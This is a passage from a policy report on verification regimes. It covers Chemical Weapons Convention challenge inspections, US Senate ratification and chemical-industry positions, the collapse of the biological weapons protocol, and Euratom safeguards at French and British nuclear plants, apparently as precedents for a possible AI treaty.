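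The chairman's draft was a compromise between these positions. An inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council voted against it, and the host would have between two and five days to prepare. Under managed access, the host could hide a great deal but could no longer refuse entry outright. This protected American agencies' secrets while giving the allies a right of entry. The Council would review each report but would not have to issue a formal verdict, because some delegations feared the effects of a public judgment.

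### What the British learned by inspecting themselves

Britain had good evidence that such a compromise could work. British officials were highly sceptical when Washington first proposed compulsory challenge inspections. They then ran six practice inspections at their own sensitive sites. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes these inspections in *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990).

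The early inspections went badly. The hosts granted access slowly and reluctantly, and the inspectors became frustrated, especially when they struggled to get into a building and then found it empty. Each refusal made them more suspicious and more demanding. The British therefore devised "random selective access", which let inspectors choose where to go but did not let them go everywhere.

One trial inspection took place at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let the inspectors choose 20 percent of the visible bunkers to enter. Some of these contained nuclear weapons, so the inspectors waited while staff covered the most revealing features, and checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about 40 zones and again offered access to a fifth of them. They covered much of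 the equipment, but nothing under a cover was large enough to matter for the treaty. Although the team included a nuclear scientist, it could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

Cooper goes too far in saying that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. As with the canisters at Votkinsk, a team choosing eight zones out of 40 would have only a 20 percent chance of finding a single illegal one. But the host can't know which zones the inspectors will pick, and may not want to run even a 20 percent risk. The exercises were also national, and a rival's experts might have understood more of what they saw.

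John Walker, a British official, later summed up the programme for a workshop recorded in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). He said that hosts could provide some form of access to even the most sensitive building, as long as they had prepared. He also warned hosts against being too helpful, because inspectors then felt they were being led.

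### Article IX, hour by hour

The right to demand an inspection is in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The timetable comes from an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The hours in the table are counted from when the team lands and apply to a site the host has not declared.

| Stage | Latest time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
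| Request | None | A member tells the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General which country it suspects, of what, and why |
| Vote | 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council may stop the inspection |
| Notice | 12 hours before landing | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| Traffic log | Hour 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
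| Perimeter | Hour 24 | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one |
| Delivery | Hour 36 | The team reaches the boundary, watches the exits and may take samples outside |
| Access | Hour 108 | The team goes in |
| End | 84 hours of inspection | The team leaves, unless the host agrees to more time |

The Council may stop an inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping one takes a three-quarters majority, which is 31 of the Council's 41 members. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, so if both have seats, the inspection goes ahead when any nine of the other 39 members do not vote to stop it.

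The OPCW chooses the team, which may not include anyone from the accusing country or the host country. The accuser can send an observer if the host agrees, and the final report must record any refusal. Inside the site, the team and the host negotiate access to each place. The host may lock away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also use the British system of random choice. Wherever it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show in some other way that it is not breaking the treaty.

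### A satellite factory under suspicion

Suppose a government builds spy satellites in a guarded compound, and a rival believes it is making nerve agent there. The rival requests an inspection, and the Council lets the request stand. The government learns the location at midnight as Monday begins, and the inspectors land at noon. The government can't plausibly deny that the compound exists, however secret it is.

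The rival rejects the requested boundary and by noon on Tuesday proposes a wider one that must include all of the original area. It takes the inspectors to the wider boundary by midnight. While the two sides negotiate, the inspectors photograph traffic at the gates and take soil and wastewater samples. If the sides can't agree within 72 hours, the rival's proposed boundary becomes final. The rival must let the inspectors in by midnight on Friday, and they can stay until noon the following Tuesday.

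The staff have already covered the satellites. They divide the building into 60 zones and let the inspectors choose 12. In one zone, a cover is large enough to hide a chemical reactor, so the staff lift one corner and an inspector looks in from the doorway. The inspectors wipe drains and air ducts for samples, and their instruments show only whether the samples contain listed chemicals. The inspectors leave with good evidence that nobody has made nerve agent in those rooms, but have learned little about the satellites.

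A guilty host could have used the week to remove evidence. It could have had 24 hours after the notice before it had to record departing vehicles, and 48 hours before inspectors watched the gates. Even then, the inspectors could not search people leaving the site or their private cars. The host would have had time to drive away a few crates of shells, but removing all traces of a production line would have been much harder. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, points out in Harris and colleagues' volume that instruments could detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nerve agent, while a militarily useful amount would be at least a ton.

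### The inspectors who watched the stockpiles go

Routine inspections were enough to verify the destruction of the American and Soviet stockpiles, without the on-demand inspections in Article IX. Members of the Convention must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch, and these inspections don't imply any accusation. Bush and Gorbachev had agreed in June 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, and the Convention required both countries to destroy all of them.

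The Convention set a deadline of ten years from 1997. Russia warned during the negotiations that it might not manage this, so the chairman wrote in a slower start and a possible extension. Both countries missed both that deadline and the extended one of 2012. Russia finished destroying its stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes on 27 September 2017. The United States, which had a smaller stockpile of nearly 28,000 tonnes and much more money, finished almost six years later, on 7 July 2023.

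The United States was also a difficult host at first. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes disputes from the first two years. The inspectors wanted to tag enough shells to check the American inventory and follow it through to destruction. American officials offered two tags per storage building, and the sides settled on three for buildings where all the shells held the same agent. The Americans also refused to let inspectors weigh one-ton containers of agent, citing safety, although companies often weigh the same type of container. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors had themselves refused to accept the outside markings on a Soviet missile as proof of what it was. On one visit, the chemical weapons inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter, and their escorts would neither lend them one nor let them buy one.

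Despite these disputes, the OPCW verified the destruction of both declared stockpiles. Smithson counts more than 500 inspections in 29 countries by June 1999, including 120 at commercial plants, though the United States had not yet opened its own chemical industry to them. Challenge inspections were meant to find hidden weapons.

### A right that nobody has used

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) stated that no member had requested such an inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. As of December 2026, that still appears to be true.

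By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay, yet neither accuser asked for an inspection. Tucker suggests that a government might hesitate because political conditions may be unfavorable, the request might reveal an intelligence source, or the accused might demand an inspection in return. He also thinks inspectors would probably not find filled munitions. They might find suspicious discrepancies instead, and a badly run inspection could damage the treaty's credibility.

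Governments have also found less confrontational ways to bring in the OPCW. It has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Britain and Germany under other parts of the Convention or decisions of its governing bodies. In January 2026, by arrangement with the new Syrian authorities, its staff visited an undeclared military base in Syria and found 14 large storage containers (OPCW, 2026). Syria under Bashar al-Assad was a harder case. After a chemical attack killed about 43 people at Douma in 2018, no government requested a challenge inspection, an option that *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called "uncharted territory".

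The Novichok poisonings are the hardest cases to explain. Less than six months after the OPCW verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, somebody in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, with a Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agent. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar poison in Siberia. Britain and Germany blamed Russia, which denied both attacks. Britain and Germany each invited the OPCW to test samples on their own soil, and it confirmed the type of poison but did not say who had used it. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries questioned Russia under the mildest part of Article IX, which gives a member ten days to answer questions about its compliance, and Russia responded with questions of its own.

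Fear of a return visit may have contributed to this restraint, since Russia could have asked to inspect Porton Down, the British defence laboratory a few miles from Salisbury. But Britain had spent years practising for such visits at more sensitive sites, so this fear is unlikely to have been the main reason.

The greater risk was that international inspectors would find nothing, and Moscow would then have claimed that they had cleared it. Britain would have had to name a particular site in Russia to request an inspection, and an assassin needs only a small bottle of poison, which anyone could carry out through the gate. Even a discovery in a laboratory might have proved little, because the Convention allows small amounts of toxic agents for research on protection. Novichoks did not appear on the Convention's lists of chemicals until June 2020, and the variant found in Navalny's samples was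 not on them even then. Russia could have used managed access to limit the analysis to listed chemicals, which would have prevented inspectors from looking for the poison in question.

The negotiators had designed challenge inspections to find factories and stockpiles large enough to matter in a war, and the threat of inspection may have discouraged some governments from building them. It did not prevent the smaller chemical attacks of recent years. The OPCW's Director-General told members in October 2025 that the Secretariat cannot begin an investigation unless a state asks (OPCW, 2025). The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, delivered in March 2026, accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and backed OPCW help for Ukraine's efforts to identify those responsible.

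## How did the United States win industry and the Senate over to chemical inspections?

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only four days before it took effect on 29 April 1997. The Clinton administration had withdrawn the treaty in September 1996, on the day of a scheduled Senate vote, because it was short of the 67 votes required, as Senator Jesse Helms later recalled in the Congressional Record. The Convention also applied to about 2,000 private chemical plants, whose owners could lobby against it, as AI companies could against an AI treaty.

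### Why the large companies agreed

The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented about 190 companies with more than 90 percent of American capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The association's president, Frederick Webber, testified on 15 April 1997 that the companies had worked on the treaty for about 20 years and had begun with many of the same worries as its critics (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). They helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, ran repeated trial inspections to test them, and tried out the reporting forms. Their top priority was protecting trade secrets.

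The rules they helped write required little of most of the industry. Senator Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, gave these figures for the plants affected.

| Chemicals | Yearly amount that brings a plant under the rules | American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and ingredients with little or no commercial use | Far below a ton | 11 |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | 1 ton for most | Fewer than 35 |
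| Schedule 3: ingredients with wide commercial use | 30 tons | About 100 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tons, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

Plants in the last group filled in a three-page form on which they did not have to name the chemicals they made. Oil refineries, breweries and makers of plastics and explosives were exempt.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, explained why the largest companies could accept inspectors. Those companies mostly made bulk chemicals such as ethylene, in plants that ran one process continuously. Anyone could license that technology or read about it, and the companies competed on plant size, location and raw material prices. Dixie made small batches of specialty chemicals by methods it had developed itself and would not sell. An inspector watching one of its reactors could learn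 the temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time, and Dixie would lose its advantage. Companies, like armies, therefore risked losing secrets to inspectors, and the bulk producers had the fewest to lose.

The companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. The Convention restricted trade in some chemicals with non-members, a penalty Washington had demanded to put pressure on other countries. Many in the industry put the loss at $600 million a year, according to a speech in the Congressional Record for 23 April 1997. That was only about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, so it can't fully explain two decades of work on the treaty. The companies may have worried more about their reputation. In 1996 the heads of 53 of them warned that the industry could lose its standing as the world's preferred supplier if the United States stayed out.

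### The firms that objected

Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, said that the association did not speak for thousands of smaller firms. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, had told the committee that large companies cope well with regulation and even benefit when it keeps out small competitors. But a third of the association's members had sales below $100 million, and a separate association of mostly small chemical makers also supported the treaty. The president of Sterling Chemicals wrote to Helms that foreign inspectors with almost unlimited access were unacceptable, while another of the company's leaders signed the association's letter of support.

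Some objections rested on misunderstandings. The oil company Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on reports about chemicals used in its three refineries. Biden replied that firms that only used those chemicals had nothing to report. Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings in ten states, said he would not go ahead with a large expansion while the treaty's effects were uncertain, but his kind of business was exempt from routine inspection. Inspectors could still visit his factories in a challenge inspection, but only if a foreign government first accused the United States of making chemical weapons there.

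Johnson's worry was more serious, and Biden accepted it as legitimate. The main reply was that a visit was unlikely. The Commerce Department expected no inspections of plants like Dixie's for at least three years. After that, inspectors could make at most 20 routine visits a year to the roughly 1,900 American sites in the last two groups of the table. If each site were equally likely to be chosen, a plant would have about a 1 percent chance of a visit in any year.

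Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had evidence that inspectors could learn a good deal. In one American trial, a team collected soil and water a few metres from buildings where workers made rocket propellant. Without anyone going inside, Livermore's analysis revealed classified ingredients. At a chemical plant, outdoor samples revealed the product and some details of the process. The chemist who described the trials conceded that Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors would not need many of the methods used on the propellant, but standard inspection equipment had been enough at the chemical plant. Bailey added that even thorough cleaning left traces in the instrument, so a careful company would have to buy the exposed parts for about $15,000 an inspection.

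Other critics questioned the industry's motives. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Heritage Foundation warned of a "Poison for Peace" program and linked the association's support to possible sales to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful and pointed to the industry's long support for export controls.

### Thirty-three conditions

The administration won over the Senate by negotiating conditions that the president would have to meet. White House officials spent about 30 hours in talks with a group set up by the Republican leader, Trent Lott, and Biden and Helms spent another 28 hours in separate talks, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). By 15 April they had agreed on 23 conditions. Two days later they had agreed on 28 conditions, including one on search warrants, and the Senate agreed to hold a vote.

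Five more conditions remained in dispute. Four would have kept the United States out of the treaty until the president could certify something largely beyond his control.

- Russia had ratified the Convention and stopped all chemical weapons activity.
- China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and other suspected possessors had also joined.
- The members had agreed to delete or amend two articles, on help against chemical attack and on trade in chemicals, which critics thought would spread dangerous technology.
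- American intelligence could effectively verify compliance.

The fifth would have barred all inspectors who came from countries that supported terrorism or had broken American nonproliferation law. A speaker in the Congressional Record warned that other governments would then shut out American inspectors.

Under the Senate's rules for the debate, all five were already in the text, and senators could only vote to remove them, each by a simple majority. If any of the first four had survived, the two-thirds vote would have approved a treaty that the president could not join. The Senate removed all five on 24 April and then approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26.

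All 45 Democrats voted in favour, so the treaty needed at least 22 Republican votes, and it got 29. The Spokesman-Review gave much of the credit to Lott's change of position. That day Clinton had sent Lott a letter promising to be ready to withdraw from the treaty if other members used the two disputed articles to weaken American chemical defences or export controls. Lott's last public worry was therefore about technology reaching Iran, not about inspectors in American factories. The industry's support and the agreed conditions had already greatly weakened the objection to factory inspections.

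Russia's parliament postponed its own decision the next day, citing the economy (RFE/RL 1997), and Russia ratified in November. If the Senate had kept the condition on Russia, the United States would have missed at least the first six months, when members were setting up the inspectorate.

### Warrants, samples and leaks

Three of the conditions the U.S. Senate (1997) adopted affected what inspectors could do. Condition 28 required the government to get a warrant if an owner refused to let them in. For a routine inspection, it would need an administrative warrant, which a judge grants if the plant is subject to inspection and the inspectors chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, it would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause, meaning evidence that someone at the site had probably broken the law.

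Bailey had warned that an accusing country need not supply evidence of that quality, and that the United States might learn the site's location only 12 hours before the inspectors landed. The short notice was the smaller problem, because the host then had several days before it had to let them in. Evidence was the main difficulty, because a government relying on a secret source might not want to show its proof to an American judge. Still, the Convention already let hosts take account of constitutional limits on searches, as long as they did not use them to hide a violation. The warrant rule was therefore compatible with the treaty, and any country with similar protections could have adopted a similar rule.

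Condition 18 forbade sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Inspectors could still test samples on site or in American laboratories. The trials Bailey described show why the government cared, since a foreign laboratory could search a sample for much more than nerve agent. But if a result were disputed, other countries would have to trust an analysis done in the accused country.

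Under Condition 16, if an OPCW employee leaked an American company's secrets and caused it a loss, the United States would withhold half its yearly dues until the organization lifted the employee's legal immunity or the company was satisfied.

### The 1998 law

American chemical plants could not begin reporting until Congress turned the treaty into domestic law. A first bill failed in 1997, after the House added a provision that the Senate did not vote on. In October 1998, Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which addressed many of the complaints from the hearing.

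Sterling had feared that American environmental and safety officials would join the visits and issue their own fines. The law barred those officials from the visits and sent an FBI agent instead. Plants could have an agreement specifying which areas, equipment and records were open to inspectors. Inspectors could not normally see research, pricing or sales data, and the owner decided who would take a sample. The law also moved much of the financial risk of espionage from companies to taxpayers. A company that lost trade secrets could sue the United States government, and once the company had shown a basic case, the government had to disprove it.

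Congress also narrowed what the inspectors would check. Biden had told the committee that the proposed rule would exempt mixtures containing less than 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The law raised that threshold to 80 percent. A plant could then make 100 tons a year of a mixture that was three-quarters phosphorus trichloride, an ingredient of nerve agents, without having to report the mixture.

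The most important exception was section 307, a single sentence that let the president deny any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States." Congress thereby gave the United States an outright veto, which the treaty did not allow.

While the bill was still before Congress, Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the veto directly contradicted the treaty and that the rule on samples could hide cheating. She predicted that other countries would use the same excuses against American requests. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so her prediction hasn't been tested in one. The veto may have given Washington another reason not to request one, since any country it accused could cite section 307.

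Two of the exceptions, on warrants and samples, were part of the bargain that produced 74 Senate votes for ratification. The agreement on warrants came on the day the Senate scheduled its vote, and Clinton had to certify the rule on samples before he could ratify. The veto became law 18 months after the vote. It may have helped the implementing bill through Congress, but it can't have been needed to join the treaty, and it did the most damage to reciprocity.

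### Why the biological protocol failed

A similar effort for biological weapons failed. In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the inspections it lacked, drawing on the chemical treaty as a model. The draft that their chairman circulated in March 2001 would have required countries to declare their biodefence programs and certain laboratories and plants. International staff would have made short visits to some of these and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July the American ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would do little to verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

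The drug industry's main association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, had urged the Senate to approve the chemical treaty but opposed routine visits under the biological one. Drug companies were closer to Dixie Chemical's position than to an ethylene producer's, because a competitor who obtained a few living cells of a production strain could grow more. Pfizer had also already had to open two sites to Russian visitors in 1994. But by 2001, largely to meet such concerns, negotiators had let the host decide much of the access visitors would get. The industry's opposition helps explain why the draft was weak and why nobody with influence in Washington fought for it, but not why the government rejected even the weak version.

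Inspections offered smaller benefits for biological weapons than for chemical ones because of the technology involved. A useful stock of nerve agent weighs a ton or more, but someone with a small vial of bacteria can grow a large amount in days, in the same fermenters that make vaccines, so negotiators could not set a comparable threshold. Yet the United States had joined the chemical treaty despite similar doubts. During the 1997 debate, Senator Jon Kyl read out a 1993 intelligence estimate, reproduced in the Congressional Record, that a determined country could hide a small chemical program from challenge inspections. The Senate approved the treaty the next day.

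Secrecy about biodefence better explains the outright refusal. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The government called the projects defensive, but inspectors might not have agreed. The chemical treaty posed less of a problem because the United States had already decided to destroy its stockpile, and by late 1997 it had let inspectors into its chemical defence sites.

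The leadership had also changed. Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, who had both opposed the chemical treaty in 1997, were vice-president and defense secretary by 2001. They faced less pressure to compromise because American exporters would lose little if the protocol failed. A more sympathetic administration might have asked for further exceptions instead of rejecting the protocol, but it would have struggled to win 67 Senate votes without industry's help.

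That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the fear they caused did not change the outcome. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the group never met again.

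## Why did France and Britain accept European inspectors at their civil nuclear plants?

When the biological talks collapsed in 2001, European inspectors had been allowed to enter France's civil nuclear plants for 43 years and Britain's for 28. The treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, gave them that right. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed it in Rome on 25 March 1957. The European Commission employs the inspectors. France was planning its first nuclear tests while it negotiated the treaty, and Britain had been a nuclear power for two decades when it joined Euratom in 1973. Both countries kept their weapons work closed to the inspectors.

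### What France got in return

In the mid-1950s France was a little ahead of its partners in nuclear research but could not afford a large nuclear industry alone. According to CVCE (1997), a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, France hoped to share the cost of civil research through Euratom and devote itself to military work. CVCE reports that France would join only if Euratom had no say over its weapons research. This condition upset West Germany, which had agreed not to make nuclear weapons and so would have to open all its nuclear material to inspection, while France would open only some.

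The Suez crisis of 1956 made both sides keener to settle. It convinced French leaders that they needed nuclear weapons as soon as possible, and it disrupted Europe's oil supplies, which strengthened the case for nuclear power. France cared more about Euratom than about the common market that the same six countries were negotiating, while the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was determined to have it. France made concessions on the market, according to CVCE's *Das Scheitern von Euratom*. In January 1957 Adenauer accepted that inspectors would stay out of defence facilities, according to CVCE.

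The six countries also needed inspectors in order to buy fuel. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains that the United States, then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, would export only to buyers who used the material for civil purposes and could trace it. Some governments also saw inspection as a way to prevent West Germany from building a bomb. France had an interest in that, and it could more easily ask for inspectors in German plants if they also visited its own. But these benefits would not have been enough without the defence exemption, which France had made a condition of joining.

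### What operators declare and inspectors may see

The safeguards chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) places most of its duties on the companies and agencies that run nuclear plants. They must declare each plant's basic technical characteristics and keep records of the nuclear material they use or produce. Operators that reprocess spent fuel, separating out its plutonium and uranium, also need the European Commission's approval for their chemical methods.

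The Commission then checks whether anyone has diverted material from the use its owner declared, but not whether that use is peaceful. Article 84 forbids inspectors to treat materials differently because of their intended use, and a declared military use does not break the treaty.

Under the treaty, inspectors "at all times have access to all places and data and to all persons" dealing with the material, as far as their task requires. The Commission must consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in its territory, but not before later ones. The government may send escorts, who must not delay the inspectors. Most visits are planned, but the treaty doesn't require notice. Across the member states, the Commission carried out 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 with at most 48 hours' notice.

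If someone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice to order it, and the president must decide within three days. In an urgent case, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. American inspectors at Votkinsk could not appeal to a court when the Soviets refused a scan.

The Commission can also punish operators with a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside management, or the removal of nuclear material. It has used these powers eight times, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. In 1990 it put a German company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under outside management. The other seven cases ended in warnings. Four went to British operators, including Sellafield in 2006, and one went to the French research centre at Cadarache in 1994. The Commission was therefore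 willing to act against operators in both nuclear-armed countries, but only with warnings.

### A batch of plutonium

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the current accounting rules. It divides plants into "material balance areas", in which the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. Suppose a French reprocessing plant sends ten kilograms of plutonium to a factory that makes reactor fuel. The factory's accounts for the year might look like this, using invented figures:

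| Event | Change (grams) | Balance (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| The batch arrives, with the sender's figure for its weight | +10,000 | 10,000 |
| The factory measures it again and finds slightly less | −10 | 9,990 |
| Finished fuel leaves for a civil reactor | −6,000 | 3,990 |
| France takes some plutonium for defence | −1,000 | 2,990 |
| The yearly stocktaking finds 2,985 grams | −5 | 2,985 |

The factory reports each change to the Commission within 15 days of the end of the month. It must use the sender's name for the batch, so inspectors can match the two plants' records and see the ten-gram difference between their measurements. The last five grams are "material unaccounted for", the gap between the recorded and actual amounts. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain a gap that size or whether someone may have removed plutonium.

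The accounts openly record the removal of the thousand grams of plutonium for defence. The reporting codes that apply from October 2028 include one for a shipment to a "non-safeguarded activity" and another for material that comes back. The inspectors know how much plutonium has been removed, but they are not allowed to track it after that.

France cannot treat all its civil material this way, because some foreign suppliers sell only for peaceful use. Such material carries a code in the accounts that identifies the supplier's conditions. An operator may mix it with other material, but the conditions then apply to the same proportion of the output.

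### One plant, two sets of rules

The defence exemption in Article 84 is quite narrow. It covers material for defence while a plant is specially processing it for that purpose, and afterwards while it is in a military establishment. The Commission's regulation is broader and exempts any material, plant or part of a plant that France has assigned to defence.

Some French plants handle both civil material and material that may go to the military. If a plant alternates between the two, it must declare its technical characteristics, and the normal accounting rules apply to the civil material. If it handles both at once, it can leave details out of its declaration for national security reasons, but it must still account for all its civil material. France and the Commission agree on the procedures for such plants. In some cases, the operator may show inspectors specially prepared records instead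 of the usual shipping documents.

The weakness of this arrangement, which resembles managed access, is that inspectors can't account for all the nuclear material in the building. They can check that the civil accounts balance, but if civil plutonium is missing, they have no right to look for it among the military stock.

The exemption depended on a plant's purpose rather than its technology. The British power stations Calder Hall and Chapelcross, for example, both sold electricity to the national grid and made material for nuclear weapons. After Britain stopped producing plutonium and uranium for weapons, Calder Hall operated under Euratom safeguards, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. Chapelcross stayed outside them because it still made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. Until 1998, the Sellafield plant also reprocessed Chapelcross's spent fuel outside safeguards.

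### What Britain volunteered

Britain accepted Euratom's inspectors when it joined the European Communities on 1 January 1973. It probably needed no separate reason, since inspection came with membership and the inspectors would not see its weapons. Before joining, the government told Euratom that certain areas in some nuclear plants would stay closed for national security, as a minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1985).

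Britain's agreement with the IAEA was voluntary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards but exempts the five recognized nuclear powers. Companies in the non-nuclear countries might therefore have faced costs and interruptions that their British competitors avoided. Britain offered to open its civil plants to inspection to remove this objection to the treaty and encourage more countries to join.

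The resulting agreement between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA took effect in August 1978. It was the first of its kind with a nuclear-armed state, according to Sudakovova's *BREXATOM* (2019). A similar agreement with France took effect in September 1981, although France had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty when that treaty opened for signature.

In March 1983 the energy minister John Moore said that the British agreement, unlike those of countries without nuclear weapons, "was not intended to provide an assurance to other Governments" that civil material would stay out of defence use (Hansard, 1983). Britain could withdraw material for national security as long as it notified the inspectors, unless a foreign supplier had restricted that material to civil use.

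The same inspections could therefore serve different purposes. IAEA inspectors in West Germany checked that nobody was using civil material to make a bomb, but in Britain, which already had the bomb, they could check only that material did not leave the civil sector without notice.

### What Britain took out

Members of Parliament kept asking what Britain had withdrawn from safeguards. Moore told them that no plutonium from the electricity boards' power stations had ever left safeguards or gone into the British defence programme. But he also said that Britain had exported plutonium to the United States under a 1959 defence agreement, before either Euratom or the IAEA was inspecting. In 1989 another minister acknowledged some permanent withdrawals but said that giving details would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1989).

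By July 1998 Britain had sent the inspectors 591 notices of withdrawal, according to Hansard (1998). That count gives little indication of how much material was withdrawn. The government said most of the notices covered temporary withdrawals, depleted uranium for shielding, or small amounts for research and analysis. According to an earlier answer in Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement*, some material went to defence sites for processing and then returned. These assurances covered only "the majority" of cases, so they did not rule out a few large withdrawals.

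That year the government promised to withdraw only small amounts of material unsuitable for nuclear explosives. In 2000 it gave Parliament a paper on past withdrawals, broken down by year, material and quantity (Hansard (2000)), and promised to publish updates annually. *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists 29 notices. Of these, 26 were for temporary use of containers with depleted uranium shielding, 408 kilograms in all. The other three covered five grams of uranium and less than a milligram of plutonium and other materials.

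### A reactor in Greenwich

Britain and the Commission also disagreed about whether Euratom's rules on radioactive waste applied to military sites. Article 37 of the treaty requires governments to send the Commission data on their plans for disposing of such waste. Britain refused to provide data on the waste from dismantling Jason, a small training and research reactor that the Ministry of Defence had operated at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996.

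The Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was a single task, whatever the source. An advocate general, who advises the Court's judges, recommended ruling against Britain, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. But in April 2005 the Court ruled in Britain's favour. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the judges concluded that military activities must lie outside the treaty altogether because it had no general exception for national defence. That conclusion is not obvious, because Article 84 does contain an exception for defence material, which would hardly be necessary if the whole treaty were civil.

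The Court dismissed a second military case against Britain in March 2006. The Commission had meanwhile complained about waste from submarine refits at Devonport (Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* (2003)) and from the weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield (Agence Europe (2004)). The Jason ruling left these complaints with little legal basis. The Court had given nuclear-armed members more protection than the wording of Article 84 did, although none of the cases was about letting safeguards inspectors into a plant.

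### British inspectors after Brexit

Britain left both Euratom and the European Union in January 2020, though the old rules applied until the end of that year. Sudakovova cites the lawyer Silke Goldberg, who considered leaving Euratom a political choice because it is legally separate from the Union. Goldberg attributed the choice to the government's reluctance to accept a foreign institution's jurisdiction. Euratom's inspectors had never been able to see military secrets, so neither Goldberg nor the government's critics had to argue about them.

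ONR took over the Commission's work of checking accounts and inspecting plants. Britain had to recruit and train inspectors, build a computer system to track nuclear material, and negotiate new agreements with supplier countries. It also needed a new agreement with the IAEA, which came into force at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, when the three-party agreement ended.

Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), Britain gives the agency a list of its civil facilities. It may remove a facility from the list, or withdraw material, for national security reasons with advance notice. It can object to individual inspectors, and it can end the agreement on six months' notice if it decides after consultation that the agreement no longer serves its purpose. If the agency cannot do its checks, its board can call on Britain to fix the problem and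 report Britain if it does not. But no foreign court can now order a British plant to admit inspectors, as the European Court could before 2021. British operators still face compulsory inspections, now carried out by Britain's own regulator.

### How strategic was the access?

Euratom's inspections of civil plants revealed little about French or British military strength. Britain first published the size of its military nuclear stocks in a defence policy review in July 1998, after 25 years of these inspections. The IAEA's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998) lists 7.6 tonnes of plutonium, 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 15,000 tonnes of other uranium. The government decided that it no longer needed 4.4 tonnes of the plutonium for defence and was placing it under safeguards, but only 0.3 tonnes of this was weapons-grade. Surplus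 uranium from warheads stayed outside safeguards because it went to fuel submarines.

France and Britain also did not have to admit a rival's inspectors. The inspectors came from Euratom, which both countries helped govern and the Soviet Union had no part in. Because no rival was involved, neither country needed parity in nuclear capability before accepting inspection. France could accept the same inspectorate as Luxembourg without first matching Luxembourg's capability or preventing Luxembourg from matching France's.

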